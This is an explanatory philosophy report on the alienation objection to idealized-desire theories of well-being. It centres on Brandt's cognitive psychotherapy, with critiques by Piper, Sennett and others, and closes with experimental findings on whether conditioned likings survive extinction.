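# Alienation objections to idealized-desire accounts of well-being

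## What is an idealized-desire account, and what is the alienation objection?

Well-being is what makes a life go well for the person living it, rather than what makes it virtuous, useful or impressive. An idealized-desire account holds that a person's well-being consists in what she would want under improved conditions, usually full information and sound reasoning. The alienation objection is that this improved version of her might want things that the actual person doesn't care about or couldn't get anything out of, and that this wouldn't make them good for her. The objection is strongest where the improvement would remove desires she acquired through upbringing, habit or reward, since those include most of her attachments.

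Idealized-desire accounts grew out of the simpler view that getting what you want is good for you. On this view, called an actual-desire account, the desires a person actually has determine what is good for her. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, explains that a desire counts as satisfied when the thing wanted comes about, whether or not the person feels any satisfaction, and that most adherents think satisfying a stronger desire brings a greater benefit. Economists adopted the idea in the twentieth century, first because desires gave them an indirect way to measure welfare and later as an account of what welfare is.

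The trouble is that people sometimes want things by mistake. Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so his mistake is not about the means to some further end. Eating it would still be bad for him, and he would probably stop wanting it if he knew what it would do to him. The obvious repair is to appeal to what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated the facts. This also helps when a desire is missing. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, supposes that he would love pineapple if he tried it but currently has no desire to try it. His lack of interest hardly shows that pineapple would do him no good.

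Desire theorists don't strictly have to idealize. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) defends the actual-desire account with a similar case, a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river that he does not know is polluted. If we compare his life up to a few minutes after he drinks, before any sickness sets in, with his life up to the same moment if he holds back, the life with the drink looks better because he has quenched his thirst. Drinking is a bad idea because the illness will frustrate many of his desires, and an actual-desire account can count those too. The satisfaction is therefore good in itself but bad all things considered. That seems a fair answer for the river and the pie, and it doesn't depend on a guess about what a better-informed person would want. The pineapple is more awkward, though an actual-desire theorist can say that the benefit arrives when the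 desire does, at the first mouthful. Still, most philosophers who have tied a person's good to her desires have chosen to idealize.

### Four formulations

The precursor of these accounts is John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. On this test, the better of two things for a person is, roughly, the one she prefers for its own sake when she is fully acquainted with both. Four later versions have shaped the debate.

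Henry Sidgwick, in his *Methods of Ethics*, considered the formula that a person's future good on the whole is what she would now desire if she accurately foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of every course open to her. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), identified a person's good with the plan of life she would choose, after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, as the best way to realize her more fundamental desires. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), gave authority only to desires that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his name for repeatedly and vividly picturing the relevant facts. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, took a person's good to be, roughly, "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

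Sidgwick did not finally accept the formula he had stated, but he supported it by noting that people think one of the worst effects of some conduct is that it changes what a person tends to desire, so that she comes to want her lesser good more than her greater. She may live to the end as a contented pig when she could have been something better. If her good were whatever she would want at each later time, there would be nothing to regret. Sidgwick's formula therefore defines her good from her present standpoint, before the damage. Even in Sidgwick, part of the appeal of idealizing is that it offers some protection against desires that a bad history has produced.

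Later writers use Railton's notation, in which A is the actual person and A+ is her idealized self. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, perfect skill in fitting means to ends, and complete, vivid knowledge of A's constitution, history and circumstances. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels wretched and longs for something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie does not realize that he is dehydrated and that milk, being hard to digest, will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how little Lonnie will enjoy drinking clear liquids and what will happen if he doesn't drink them. If Lonnie-Plus were about to take Lonnie's place, he would want himself to desire clear liquids once there, so on Railton's account clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

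Railton's A+ reports what he would want A to want or seek in A's own position, not what he wants for himself. This is an important difference from other idealized-desire accounts, which make A's good depend on what A+ wants for A+. Railton also thinks that the underlying facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make the liquids good, rather than the wishes of Lonnie-Plus. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would have these wishes.

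Most versions also need to restrict which informed desires count toward a person's good. A fully informed person might want a stranger's child to recover, or want to give up her own comfort for a cause, and it would be odd to count all of that as her own good. If every informed desire counted, knowing self-sacrifice would be impossible. Defenders therefore usually count only some of what A+, the fully informed version of A, wants, often what she wants for herself or for A. Sobel concedes that nobody has found it easy to say which desires should count.

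### A thought that changed sides

Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) traces the attraction of these accounts to two intuitions, that a person's good depends on what motivates her and that informed motivations are better than uninformed ones. Railton appeals to something like the second when he describes a person who wants something but wonders whether it is really good for her. Typically, she suspects that she knows too little about it or that a few striking features have captivated her. Her doubt would shrink if she learned that she would still want it if she knew all the facts, and grow if she learned that she wouldn't.

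Together, the two intuitions lead to A+, but they are in tension. One makes a person's good depend on her own motivations, while the other favors informed motivations and so allows information to change her. Neither specifies how much she can change before her good no longer depends on motivations that are her own. In Lonnie's case the change is trivial, because he and Lonnie-Plus both want Lonnie to feel better and disagree only about the milk. But with enough information, or sufficiently disturbing information, A+ might disagree with A about what is worth wanting in the first place.

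Philosophers usually state the worry in Railton's own words. In *Facts and Values*, also published in 1986, he wrote that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". Denying this, he said, would mean holding "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers disagree about what exactly the remark demands, but it clearly counts against objective theories of well-being, on which some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whatever her attitude to them. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, gives the case of Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless to her, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. Someone who insisted that work, family and religion were still good in themselves for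 Ann would seem to be talking about somebody else. Heathwood's survey of desire accounts treats this thought as one of the main arguments for them, since wanting something is the most obvious way of finding it attractive.

Now suppose that Ann's good depends on what Ann-Plus would want, and not on a list of objective goods. Ann-Plus has vividly imagined every life open to Ann and would choose a life of solitary scholarship. Ann has considered scholarship, and it appeals to her as little as her religion does. A standard she does not share still assigns her a good that does not move her, and it may help her very little that the standard comes from an idealized version of herself. The worry about alienation, which had favoured desire accounts over objective ones, therefore came to count against the most popular desire accounts.

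Railton's requirement concerns what a person would find attractive if she were "rational and aware", and an idealized-desire account meets that almost automatically. The philosopher David Enoch, whose argument Sobel sets out in order to answer, contends that this wording does not protect Railton's account, because the intuition concerns a link between a person's good and the person as she actually is. Sobel replies that we need not feel alienated from a good merely because we did not know that we would like it. A person who has never tasted butter pecan ice cream, but would love it, has a perfectly good connection with it. Sobel is surely right about the ice cream, so proponents of the objection have to show that some differences between A and A+ are unlike the difference between not having tasted something and having tasted it.

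### Intrinsic, instrumental and learned desires

The most likely differences of that kind involve desires that information would take away. Identifying those desires requires distinguishing intrinsic desires, which are for something for its own sake, from instrumental desires, which are for something as a means. Desire accounts generally count only intrinsic desires. Heathwood illustrates why with a skier who wants snow in the mountains only so that her trip will go well. She has to cancel the trip, and then it snows. She got what she wanted, but it did her no good.

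In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin (1991) uses a drink of water to explain the difference between intrinsic desires, which he calls "basic", and instrumental ones. Ordinarily, we want the drink for its own sake, and we want to turn on the tap because we want the drink and believe the tap will provide it. But he then imagines a woman who, after years of associating turning taps with the pleasure of cool water, has unusually come to want to turn on taps for its own sake. She will still want to even if she is told that the water is off or that she isn't thirsty.

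Her desire is intrinsic, although it grew out of an instrumental one. Hubin classifies a desire by how it currently relates to the person's other desires and beliefs, not by how it came about. A "learned desire" is an intrinsic desire that someone acquired through experience, by association, reward or upbringing, including one that began as a desire for a means.

Information affects the two sorts of desire differently. Another of Hubin's characters wants to make money on the stock market and therefore wants to buy shares in Megamotors, which is about to crash. If she learns of the crash, she should lose her desire for the shares, because it rested entirely on her wish for money and her belief that the shares would bring it. The desire of the woman at the tap doesn't rest on a belief that could be corrected, and she need not be mistaken about anything. She may still want to turn the tap while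 knowing exactly how her desire arose and that a dry tap will bring her nothing to drink. If full information would rid her of the desire, it would have to do so in some way other than by exposing a mistake, and Brandt thought he could describe one.

The taps probably explain much of why a newcomer to the debate might feel that a desire with a history like hers should go anyway. A man might take up the cello as a boy to please his mother and, long after her death, play because he loves playing. Association and reward produced his desire too, and it has outlasted its original support, but few people would call it a malfunction. Heathwood similarly argues that an objectionable origin is not enough to make a desire defective. His example is a man who buys a vacuum-powered haircutting device because late-night advertising has worked on him. The device does the man no good if he loses interest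 once it arrives, but he is better off for having it if he is glad of it and stays glad, however he came to want it. Whether or not Heathwood is right about the advertising, anyone who discounted every desire with this kind of history would discount most of what people love.

### The objection in premises

With A and A+ in place, the alienation objection runs as follows.

1. If an idealized-desire account is true, then whatever A+ would want (for herself or for A, depending on the account) is good for A.
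2. A+ could want something to which A lacks a certain connection.
3. Nothing is good for A unless she has that connection to it.
4. So A+ could want something that is not good for A.
5. So the idealized-desire account is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the main question is what "a certain connection" means. Critics have interpreted this phrase differently, often without saying so, and the name "alienation objection" now covers three different objections. Each alleges a gap between A and A+.

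One is a gap in benefit, where A, as she is, cannot get anything out of what A+ wants. James Griffin, himself a defender of informed desires, raised this problem in *Well-Being* (1986) with the example of caviar. If he fully appreciated everything there is to want, he wrote, he would want much that he does not want now. But he has not had that education, and without it he might get nothing from the things he would then want. He would get nothing from caviar, for example, unless someone first trained his palate.

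Another is a gap in caring, where A has no reason to care about what A+ wants because nothing in her present concerns leads towards it. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, cites Connie Rosati's statement of the principle behind this complaint, that a thing can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. This is a form of what this report calls the engagement requirement, which says that something is good for a person only if it connects with what she finds, or could find, attractive. The words "could find" matter because a principle that required her to care already would rule out Sobel's pineapple, along with everything else she has yet to discover.

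The third alleged gap concerns who is doing the valuing. Raibley observes that a person's idealized counterpart might differ from her so much that its preferences no longer seem a reliable guide to her good. He lists David Velleman, Rosati, Loeb and, in earlier work, Sobel himself among those who have raised difficulties of this sort. A+ might, for example, have lost every attachment that A learned, including those to her language, her faith, her home town and her brother. Even if this A+ chose kindly on A's behalf, her choices might express concerns that A has never had. A+ would then be a different valuer from A, and it is unclear why her wishes should settle anything about what is good for A.

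Each of these gaps can occur without the others. Someone might care very much about becoming a person who enjoys caviar but still gag on it, so she cares without benefiting. Someone else might greatly enjoy dancing if she were dragged to it, though nothing in her present outlook gives her any reason to go. And even if A would both enjoy and welcome what A+ chose for her, one could still ask why A+ was entitled to choose it.

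The critic's task also depends on the version of the objection. If the missing connection is benefit, premise 3 is close to a truism, since what is good for a person just is what benefits her. The dispute is then over premise 2, and a critic has to show that the caviar brings Griffin nothing without assuming that the idealized-desire account is false. Griffin does this by pointing to what he would be glad to have and would get something out of. If the missing connection is caring, premise 2 is easy to grant, but anyone who believes in objective goods will reject premise 3. If the complaint is that A+ is a different valuer, a critic has to say how much change is too much, because every idealization changes the person somewhat and nobody thinks that learning about an allergy makes her a different valuer.

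Replies likewise answer some versions of the objection better than others. If A+ chooses for A in A's own situation, as in Railton's account, A+ can take A's untrained palate into account and not choose caviar for her. This helps answer the worry that A+'s choices won't benefit A, but it does less to answer the doubt that A+ shares enough of A's concerns to speak for her.

### How much learned desire goes

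Idealized-desire accounts vary a great deal in how much of A remains in A+, and this determines how wide the gaps are. Some ask for very little improvement. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams, writing about reasons for action, required only that the agent have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. The tap woman would meet Williams's requirement and keep her desire. On Rawls's account, the ideal plan serves the person's more fundamental desires, so a learned attachment that is fundamental to her helps to select the plan unless careful reflection changes it. Railton lets A+ know everything, but A+ must take into account A's existing tastes and her ability to acquire new ones, so even a learned taste that A+ did not share could affect what is good for A.

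Learned desires are most vulnerable on Brandt's account, because a desire keeps its authority only if it would survive repeated and vivid attention to the facts. Even a desire that is intrinsic, central to a person's life and free of any false belief about means loses its authority if such attention would extinguish it. Hubin gives the example of the desire to have children, which would count as irrational if it could not withstand the appropriate number of vivid encounters with dirty nappies, sleepless nights and endless squabbles.

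## How is full information supposed to remove learned desires?

Brandt thought that dwelling on facts could undo a desire in roughly the way experience first produced it. Hubin's tap woman has no false belief to correct, but she might unlearn her love of turning taps by picturing, often and vividly enough, what turning one does and doesn't bring her. She doesn't have to do anything else, though her desire may survive the exercise.

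Brandt wanted a way to criticize desires without relying on anyone's values. David Hume had left little room for this, since he held that reason can condemn a passion only if the passion rests on a false supposition or leads someone to choose the wrong means. Brandt thought we could also criticize a desire by asking what it would be "if it were maximally influenced by evidence and logic" (quoted in Sennett, *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*).

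### The procedure

Brandt defines cognitive psychotherapy as confronting desires with relevant information by representing that information repeatedly, in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time. He develops and defends this definition over almost a hundred pages.

The information has to be available to the person. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a philosophy course handout, explains "available" as whatever the person could in theory learn through the science and methods of their time. Brandt's idealized self therefore knows much less than Railton's A+. If nobody can yet discover that a woman's favorite food is slowly poisoning her, that fact can't count against her liking for it. The handout reasonably questions why such facts should be excluded.

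The information also has to be relevant, and Brandt counts it as relevant if it would affect the desire in either direction. Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, quotes an earlier paper in which Brandt says that people could "clean up" their desires by bringing to mind the facts that would strengthen a desire as well as those that would weaken it. So the would-be parent in Hubin's example has to picture the child's first steps as well as the dirty nappies.

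To picture something in an ideally vivid way, a person must be alert, imagine it in plenty of detail and feel no doubt that it is true. He may also need to picture it more than once. A smoker who has read the warning on the packet knows that smoking causes lung cancer, but Brandt asks more of him. He would have to imagine the diagnosis, the breathlessness and the conversation with his children, and do so on many occasions, presumably including some when he is about to light up.

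Brandt also bars influence from evaluative language, extrinsic rewards and punishments, artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, and the prestige of another person. Sennett explains that any of these could bring somebody's values into the process. If the smoker stopped wanting cigarettes because a doctor he admired called them disgusting, we would learn that the doctor had influenced him, but not whether the facts alone would have changed his desire.

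Sennett doubts that Brandt can cleanly separate the effect of facts from other influences. Brandt's evidence comes from therapies that work, but many of them combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, apparently because people take in information about their desires more readily when they are relaxed. The success of these therapies is therefore weak evidence of what the facts would do alone. Sennett also points out that Brandt keeps repetition, vividness and good timing, although a person can form a belief properly without any of them. This second complaint seems to me more serious, because repetition makes much more sense as a way to retrain a response than as a way to inform someone.

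### Rational desire as what survives

In a 1969–70 paper, Brandt called a person's intrinsic desire irrational if it would not survive that person's vivid awareness of knowable propositions, and rational otherwise. In his book, which uses slightly different wording, a desire is rational if it would survive or result from careful cognitive psychotherapy, and irrational if it can't survive alongside clear and repeated judgments about established facts. The same definitions apply to aversions.

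When Brandt calls a desire rational, he means only that it isn't irrational to have it, not that it would be irrational to lack it. Sennett objects that this leaves no room for desires that are neither rational nor irrational. He suggests that we might call a desire irrational if the facts would change it, rational if they would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if they would have no effect. Brandt gives no argument against a third category.

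Whether a desire is rational also depends on whose it is. Suppose two sisters know the same facts and both want children. They picture those facts equally vividly, but only one of them still wants children afterwards. Her desire is rational and her sister's was irrational. Sennett finds this odd because when we assess a belief, we ask whether the person responded to the evidence as she should have, as well as how she did respond.

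Adrian Piper makes a related point in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of her book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. She compares Brandt's test with Mill's appeal to competent judges. Perhaps the judges' experience lets them recognize that a pleasure is higher, or perhaps the pleasure is higher because they prefer it. Piper thinks that Mill meant the first and that Brandt's view is equivalent to the second. For Brandt, a desire is rational because it survives the test, for whatever reason, rather than surviving because the person sees that it is rational.

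Brandt then proposed to replace "good" with "rationally desired". He presented this as a reform of moral language that would let us make every identifiable point we now make with "good", and some we can't. Sennett replies that "good" may also prescribe, as R. M. Hare argued, and that a description of someone's surviving desires may not. Applied to well-being, Brandt's proposal is that satisfying a person's rational desires is what is good for her.

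Brandt's account of rational desire also affects how he judges actions. As Hubin explains, Brandt calls an action rational "to a first approximation" if the agent would do it with her present desires and the best possible grasp of the facts. To be fully rational, it must be what she would do with that same grasp of the facts if all her desires were rational. A smoker who knows the risks and still prefers to smoke may be rational to a first approximation when he lights up, but he isn't fully rational if his craving would fade under cognitive psychotherapy and he would then not smoke.

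### How desires are learned and unlearned

Brandt took his account of why desires would fade from the psychology of conditioning. Piper describes three ways that, on Brandt's view, we learn to want or avoid things. In classical conditioning, something innately pleasant repeatedly accompanies something neutral, until a person responds to the neutral thing as she did to the pleasant one. For example, a baby who hears her mother's voice while she enjoys being warm and fed comes to love the voice. In direct conditioning, something unpleasant repeatedly accompanies the thought of something pleasant, until the person withdraws from the pleasant thing. In stimulus generalization, a liking spreads to similar things, and the more similar they are, the stronger the liking. A boy who loves his grandmother's spaniel tends to like other spaniels too, and terriers somewhat less.

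There are also three ways to unlearn a desire. In counterconditioning, something unpleasant replaces the pleasant accompaniment. In what Brandt calls inhibition, the pleasant thing stops following, and the learned response eventually dies away (extinction). In discrimination, the person reminds herself how the particular thing she likes differs from other things that resemble it. Piper considers discrimination the most important of these for Brandt's argument.

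The ordinary way to extinguish the tap woman's desire would be to turn off the water and let her keep turning taps for weeks with nothing coming out. In cognitive psychotherapy, she only thinks about this. Brandt calls the process "self-stimulation" because he treats the fact she represents to herself as a stimulus in its own right. He therefore needs a vividly imagined dry tap to affect her in something like the way a real one would. Piper finds this unconvincing because Brandt says too little about how the words people repeat to themselves connect with emotion, desire and memory.

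Even if repeatedly picturing facts does shift a desire, other things can too. Sennett lists drugs, behavior modification, classical conditioning and psychoanalysis. If a pill would rid the woman of her fondness for taps, nobody would infer that the fondness had been answerable to chemistry all along, and it isn't clear why we should draw the parallel conclusion about facts. Drugs can also change beliefs, but we can say that a drug disrupts the normal process of forming beliefs, while evidence is part of that process. Sennett knows of no comparable argument that repeatedly picturing facts is part of the normal process of forming desires rather than a disruption of it.

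### Four kinds of mistaken desire

Brandt didn't expect every learned desire to go. Between pages 115 and 126 of his book, he describes four kinds of desire that he regards as mistaken. Piper's account of them, with her illustrations, is roughly this:

1. Some desires depend on false beliefs. A man wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks it will satisfy his parents' wish for his lifelong financial security. He then discovers that they care more about whether he is happy, and don't think that happiness requires financial security.
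2. Others come from misleading advertising or cultural bias and not from experience of the thing itself. Someone dislikes the idea of a low-prestige occupation that is actually quite satisfying to do.
3. Others come from generalizing from untypical examples. A dog once bit someone, and he now assumes that all dogs are apt to bite.
4. Severe deprivation in early life produces others. Childhood powerlessness may lead to a drive to accumulate power, poverty to a drive for wealth, and neglect to a craving for recognition.

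The man who is afraid of dogs is the example that best fits Brandt's theory. His fear has spread from the dog that bit him to all other dogs, and discrimination is a plausible remedy. He can think about that dog, then about his neighbor's elderly Labrador, and dwell on the differences.

The would-be stockbroker is a less suitable example. As Piper describes him, he wants the job as a means to pleasing his parents, so, like Hubin's investor in Megamotors, he can drop the desire without any reconditioning. He would be a better example if he had begun to want the job because of his mistake about his parents and had since come to want it for its own sake, but then learning the truth about them might not affect his desire.

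Piper doubts whether desires that grew out of deprivation would fade. A rich woman who reflects on her early poverty may well want her wealth more, because she can congratulate herself on how far she has come. Or the desire may be so deep in her character that nothing will remove it.

None of these histories makes a desire irrational on Brandt's definition. They give us reason to expect that the desire wouldn't survive full information, but if it did, it would be rational whatever its history. Brandt is therefore more lenient about origins than his list suggests. In Heathwood's example, a man wants a haircutting device because of late-night advertising, and his desire could still be rational. Shope still thinks that Brandt neglects how a desire's standing can change during a person's actual life. A belief that began as a prejudice can later acquire good evidence, and Shope thinks that something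 similar can happen to a desire.

### From condensed milk to Christmas carols

Piper's main illustration of the theory is a craving for condensed milk. Infants instinctively desire nurture, and some may get condensed milk when they receive care, so they come to associate the two. As adults, they may have an overwhelming craving for condensed milk and indulge it to the exclusion of friendship and other sources of emotional support.

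Suppose one of these adults, a man who reaches for a tin whenever he is lonely, undergoes cognitive psychotherapy. He repeatedly pictures finishing the tin and being just as alone as before, reminds himself that what comforted him as a baby was the person who fed him, and imagines an evening with friends. Picturing the milk without the comfort is meant to extinguish the craving, and dwelling on the difference between milk and affection is meant to help him discriminate between them. If the craving shrinks as a result, it was irrational.

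Piper says that Brandt would call the craving irrational because it rests on the mistaken assumption that nurture and condensed milk necessarily go together. But the man needn't believe this. If asked, he would say that a tin of milk can't love him. If he did believe that it could, he would want the milk at least partly as a means, and correcting the belief would be enough. If he doesn't, the facts weaken his craving by retraining him rather than by correcting a mistake. Piper makes a similar complaint. She accuses Brandt of conflating conditioning, which works by association, with rational deliberation, and concludes that he has explained how to distinguish psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

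I think the example is persuasive mostly because the craving lost the man his friends. A woman with the same infancy and the same association might have plenty of friends and like a spoonful of condensed milk on Sundays. The exercise that cures him might also dull her pleasure, and it's hard to see what would be irrational about the pleasure or what she would gain by losing it. Piper's other example is more favorable to Brandt. It concerns people who associated play with their parents' disapproval as children and have become joyless adults, averse to relaxation and humor. They may well half expect something bad to happen if they enjoy themselves, and if so, that expectation is a mistake the facts can correct.

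Brandt saw the problem with the Sunday spoonful, though he used other examples. On page 144, he considers a test that would call a response irrational if it could conceivably narrow or partly extinguish when a person repeatedly reminded herself of the difference between what she has learned to respond to and what originally produced the response. This test would condemn "virtually all learned likes and desires", and he lists among them a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother, and even the desire for one's own happiness.

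This could work on a woman's affection for her mother, for example. On the conditioning story, she came to love her mother as a child because her mother was there when food, warmth and comfort arrived. As an adult, she buys her own food and pays for her own heating. If she reminded herself every morning that her mother is one thing and being warm and fed is another, her affection might conceivably cool a little. Piper explains that the problem is so general because every desire comes from conditioning that was peculiar in some of its details. Every particular thing a person wants also differs somewhat from the other things she learned to want along with it, so there is always some difference for her to dwell on.

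Brandt wanted the test to "keep some touch with reality", so he restricted it, counting a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation would actually diminish it. Affection for one's mother is therefore not irrational as long as it wouldn't fade, even if we can imagine it fading.

Piper replies that this does not establish a distinction. "Would" already refers to an imagined situation, so in both cases we are only conceiving of a desire being extinguished, and "actually" adds nothing. If Brandt had written "will actually diminish", he would have clearly distinguished what happens from what is conceivable. But he would then have had to wait and see what became of each desire before judging it, and he needs to judge some in advance because he wants to argue that benevolent desires are rational.

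The logical half of Piper's reply seems too quick. Brandt is entitled to distinguish what would happen from what we can imagine happening. We can conceive of a gold ring dissolving in water, but it wouldn't, whereas a sugar lump would, even if nobody ever puts it in water. Piper has a stronger point about how we could know what would happen. We know about sugar because we have put a lot of it in water. Hardly anyone has spent months trying to discriminate her mother from warmth and food, so for most attachments we would have to rely on the general theory of learning, the same theory that suggested nearly everything might fade.

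Brandt's restriction, "only to the extent", also makes irrationality a matter of degree. If the exercise would reduce a woman's affection for her mother by a third, the affection is presumably irrational to that extent. On the common view that satisfying a stronger desire brings a greater benefit, her mother's company would do her somewhat less good than she thinks, although she has made no mistake about her mother.

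### Desires too firmly learned to move

Brandt's test can also count too many desires as rational. He acknowledges that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that neither inhibition nor anything else will extinguish them, and remarks that "by my definition these qualify as rational". He notes that this implication may be surprising but doesn't seem troubled by it.

Sennett objects that Brandt's account makes some compulsive desires rational. He gives the examples of a man who eats compulsively although he is fully aware of the danger to himself, and an alcoholic who can't control his drinking even after losing his family, job and friends. If knowing the facts doesn't remove these desires, they are rational in Brandt's sense. A defender might say that the alcoholic can't really have appreciated the facts, or he would have stopped wanting to drink. Sennett answers that this is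 speculation at best and begs the question at worst. The alcoholic has faced his losses every day, about as vividly as anyone could. Sennett adds that if an adult's psychosis were so severe that cognitive methods had no effect, all of that person's desires would come out as rational.

Brandt's notion of relevance makes the problem worse. Piper imagines that she wants alcoholic oblivion and that nothing she reads in a medical journal about alcohol's effects on the liver changes this desire. Brandt counts information as relevant only if it would change the desire, so the damage to her liver is irrelevant to whether her desire is rational, and nobody can object that she is ignoring an important fact.

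Noah Lemos, whose criticisms Sennett reports, also doubts that cognitive psychotherapy would remove every intense craving, and he questions why being free of such cravings should be part of acting rationally. More generally, he thinks that some desires and actions we naturally consider rational are irrational under Brandt's definitions, and vice versa.

These two kinds of error probably have the same cause. How well a desire resists extinction depends partly on how early and how firmly a person learned it, which can have little to do with how much she values its object. A mild, contented fondness for carols might fade under the treatment while a hated compulsion stayed just as strong. Sennett's third category would at least let us avoid calling the compulsion rational, but we would still have to decide whether satisfying non-rational desires is good for a person. If it is, the compulsion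 again counts toward her well-being, and if it isn't, any love that the facts leave unchanged stops counting too.

Norman Daniels, another critic whom Sennett discusses, thinks Brandt's method is too weak to correct stubborn mistakes. It excludes experts, drugs and behavior modification, and Daniels suspects that the classical learning theory behind it is only a fragment of an adequate one. He suggests using more powerful techniques on desires that are clearly mistaken. But we would then need a way to tell that a desire is mistaken without seeing whether it survives the method. Brandt's list of four kinds of mistaken desire can't provide one, because under his definition a desire's history isn't enough to condemn it.

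Daniels's main charge is that Brandt can't consistently keep two of his commitments. One is that justification in ethics must rest on facts and logic alone. The other, which Daniels calls the "disalienation constraint", is that a moral code must appeal to the agent's actual desires or to her rational desires. A code can meet this constraint by appealing only to her rational desires, yet still be alien to her. For example, a woman might be devoted to her village, though her devotion wouldn't survive cognitive psychotherapy. She hasn't had the treatment and loves the village as much as ever, so she could still find a code quite alien if it appealed only to the desires that would survive. A code that appealed to her devotion would engage her, but it would rest on a desire that facts and logic would have removed.

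### Accounts without a purge

Sidgwick, Railton and David Lewis don't prescribe anything like this treatment. On their accounts, a person's desires change only if knowing or imagining the facts changes them.

Brandt could say much the same about his own view, since he bars every influence except information. The main difference is that his view requires repetition. Under Sidgwick's formula, the tap woman would foresee that the tap will run dry and imagine standing there with her hand on it. If she still wanted to turn it, the desire would remain part of her good, and she would not have to repeat the exercise every day until the desire gave way.

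On Railton's account, it might not matter if the desire did give way, since an idealized self (A+) who had lost all interest in taps could still want the woman to go on turning them. But the answer then comes from someone else's wishes. The MIT handout, which calls the idealized self "Super Sally", uses Loeb's argument to make this point. Brandt's version stays close to how the person herself would respond but leaves out any information she couldn't take in, while Railton's includes all the information but relies on what Super Sally wants rather than what the person wants.

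Learned desires may also disappear under Sidgwick's formula, even though it isn't designed to remove them. The man who took up the cello to please his mother might stop caring about playing after a single complete and vivid view of his life and of every other life open to him. Sidgwick's formula would then exclude the cello from his good, just as Brandt's test would.

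## Do learned desires fade when people face the facts?

A desire is rational in Brandt's sense if it would survive repeated, vivid attention to the facts. The experiments that come closest to testing this use a simpler procedure. Psychologists give people a new liking or fear in the laboratory, show or tell them that whatever produced it has stopped, and measure how much of it remains. On the whole, people soon stop fearing a shock when they learn that no more shocks are coming, but they tend to keep liking or disliking a thing after it stops being paired with something pleasant or unpleasant.

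### Likings that outlast their cause

Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much people like something because it has appeared with something else they already like or dislike. On Brandt's view, a baby comes to love her mother's voice in much this way. *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) pooled 214 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.58), which psychologists usually call medium-sized.

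To extinguish such a liking, experimenters repeatedly present the thing on its own. Baeyens, Crombez and colleagues (1988), in *Once in Contact Always in Contact*, found that this did not weaken the likings, which were still there two months later. Hofmann and colleagues had far more data and found that the effects were weaker after extinction than before it. Gast and De Houwer, in *The Influence of Extinction and Counterconditioning Instructions on Evaluative Conditioning Effects*, suggest that some of the individual studies were too small to detect the decline, but add that the remaining effects were substantial.

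Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues (2020) ran seven preregistered studies with 1,071 participants, reported in *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning*. Participants learned which keys to press when they saw pictures of food or Chinese characters. One made-up brand name appeared after they responded to appetizing food or to one of the characters. Another appeared after they responded to revolting food or to a different character. Participants came to prefer the brand that followed the appetizing food (d = 1.25, where d is a difference in standard deviations). They also preferred the character that shared its brand name (d = 0.93), though that character had never appeared with the food.

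The researchers then broke these connections, for example by no longer showing the brand names or by showing the characters alone. People who went through this phase differed from people who skipped it by only 0.02 in their preference between the brands and 0.06 in their preference between the characters. The figure for the characters is more informative because one of the procedures kept showing the brand names after the food. The confidence interval for the characters is compatible with a drop of about 0.1 at most.

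Learned likings can weaken somewhat more than this. In *Loneliness and the persistence of fear* (2024), participants rated images right after the experimenters paired them with something positive, and again two weeks after an extinction procedure. The test statistics imply that liking fell by roughly 0.2 standard deviations among 308 less lonely participants and 0.3 among 474 lonelier ones, though some of this may be ordinary forgetting. Gawronski, Gast and De Houwer (2015), in *Is Evaluative Conditioning Really Resistant to Extinction?*, report evidence that people's judgments can change without a change in the underlying evaluation.

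Suppose someone idealized in Brandt's way had taken part in the brand-name experiment. She would know that she prefers one name only because of pictures of food, and she could look at the name without the pictures as often as she liked. She would probably still prefer it, and her preference would be rational by Brandt's definition.

The same evidence gives Brandt some help with affection for one's mother. If a half-hour-old liking for a brand name barely weakens when the name is separated from food, a woman's lifelong affection for her mother may well survive when she reminds herself that her mother isn't the same thing as warmth and food. But then the liking for the brand name also passes Brandt's test, for the same reason.

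Pairing a liked thing with something unpleasant (counterconditioning) tends to reduce liking more than presenting the thing alone. Gast and De Houwer cite a few studies that consistently found this, although Hughes and colleagues found only a weak effect (d = −0.20, with a confidence interval that just includes zero). Brandt's smoker does something similar when he pictures his diagnosis. Cognitive psychotherapy is therefore probably more effective against desires that have painful consequences than against odd but harmless ones, which is roughly what Brandt would want. But many good things, such as having children, also have painful consequences, so the therapy could weaken desires for them too.

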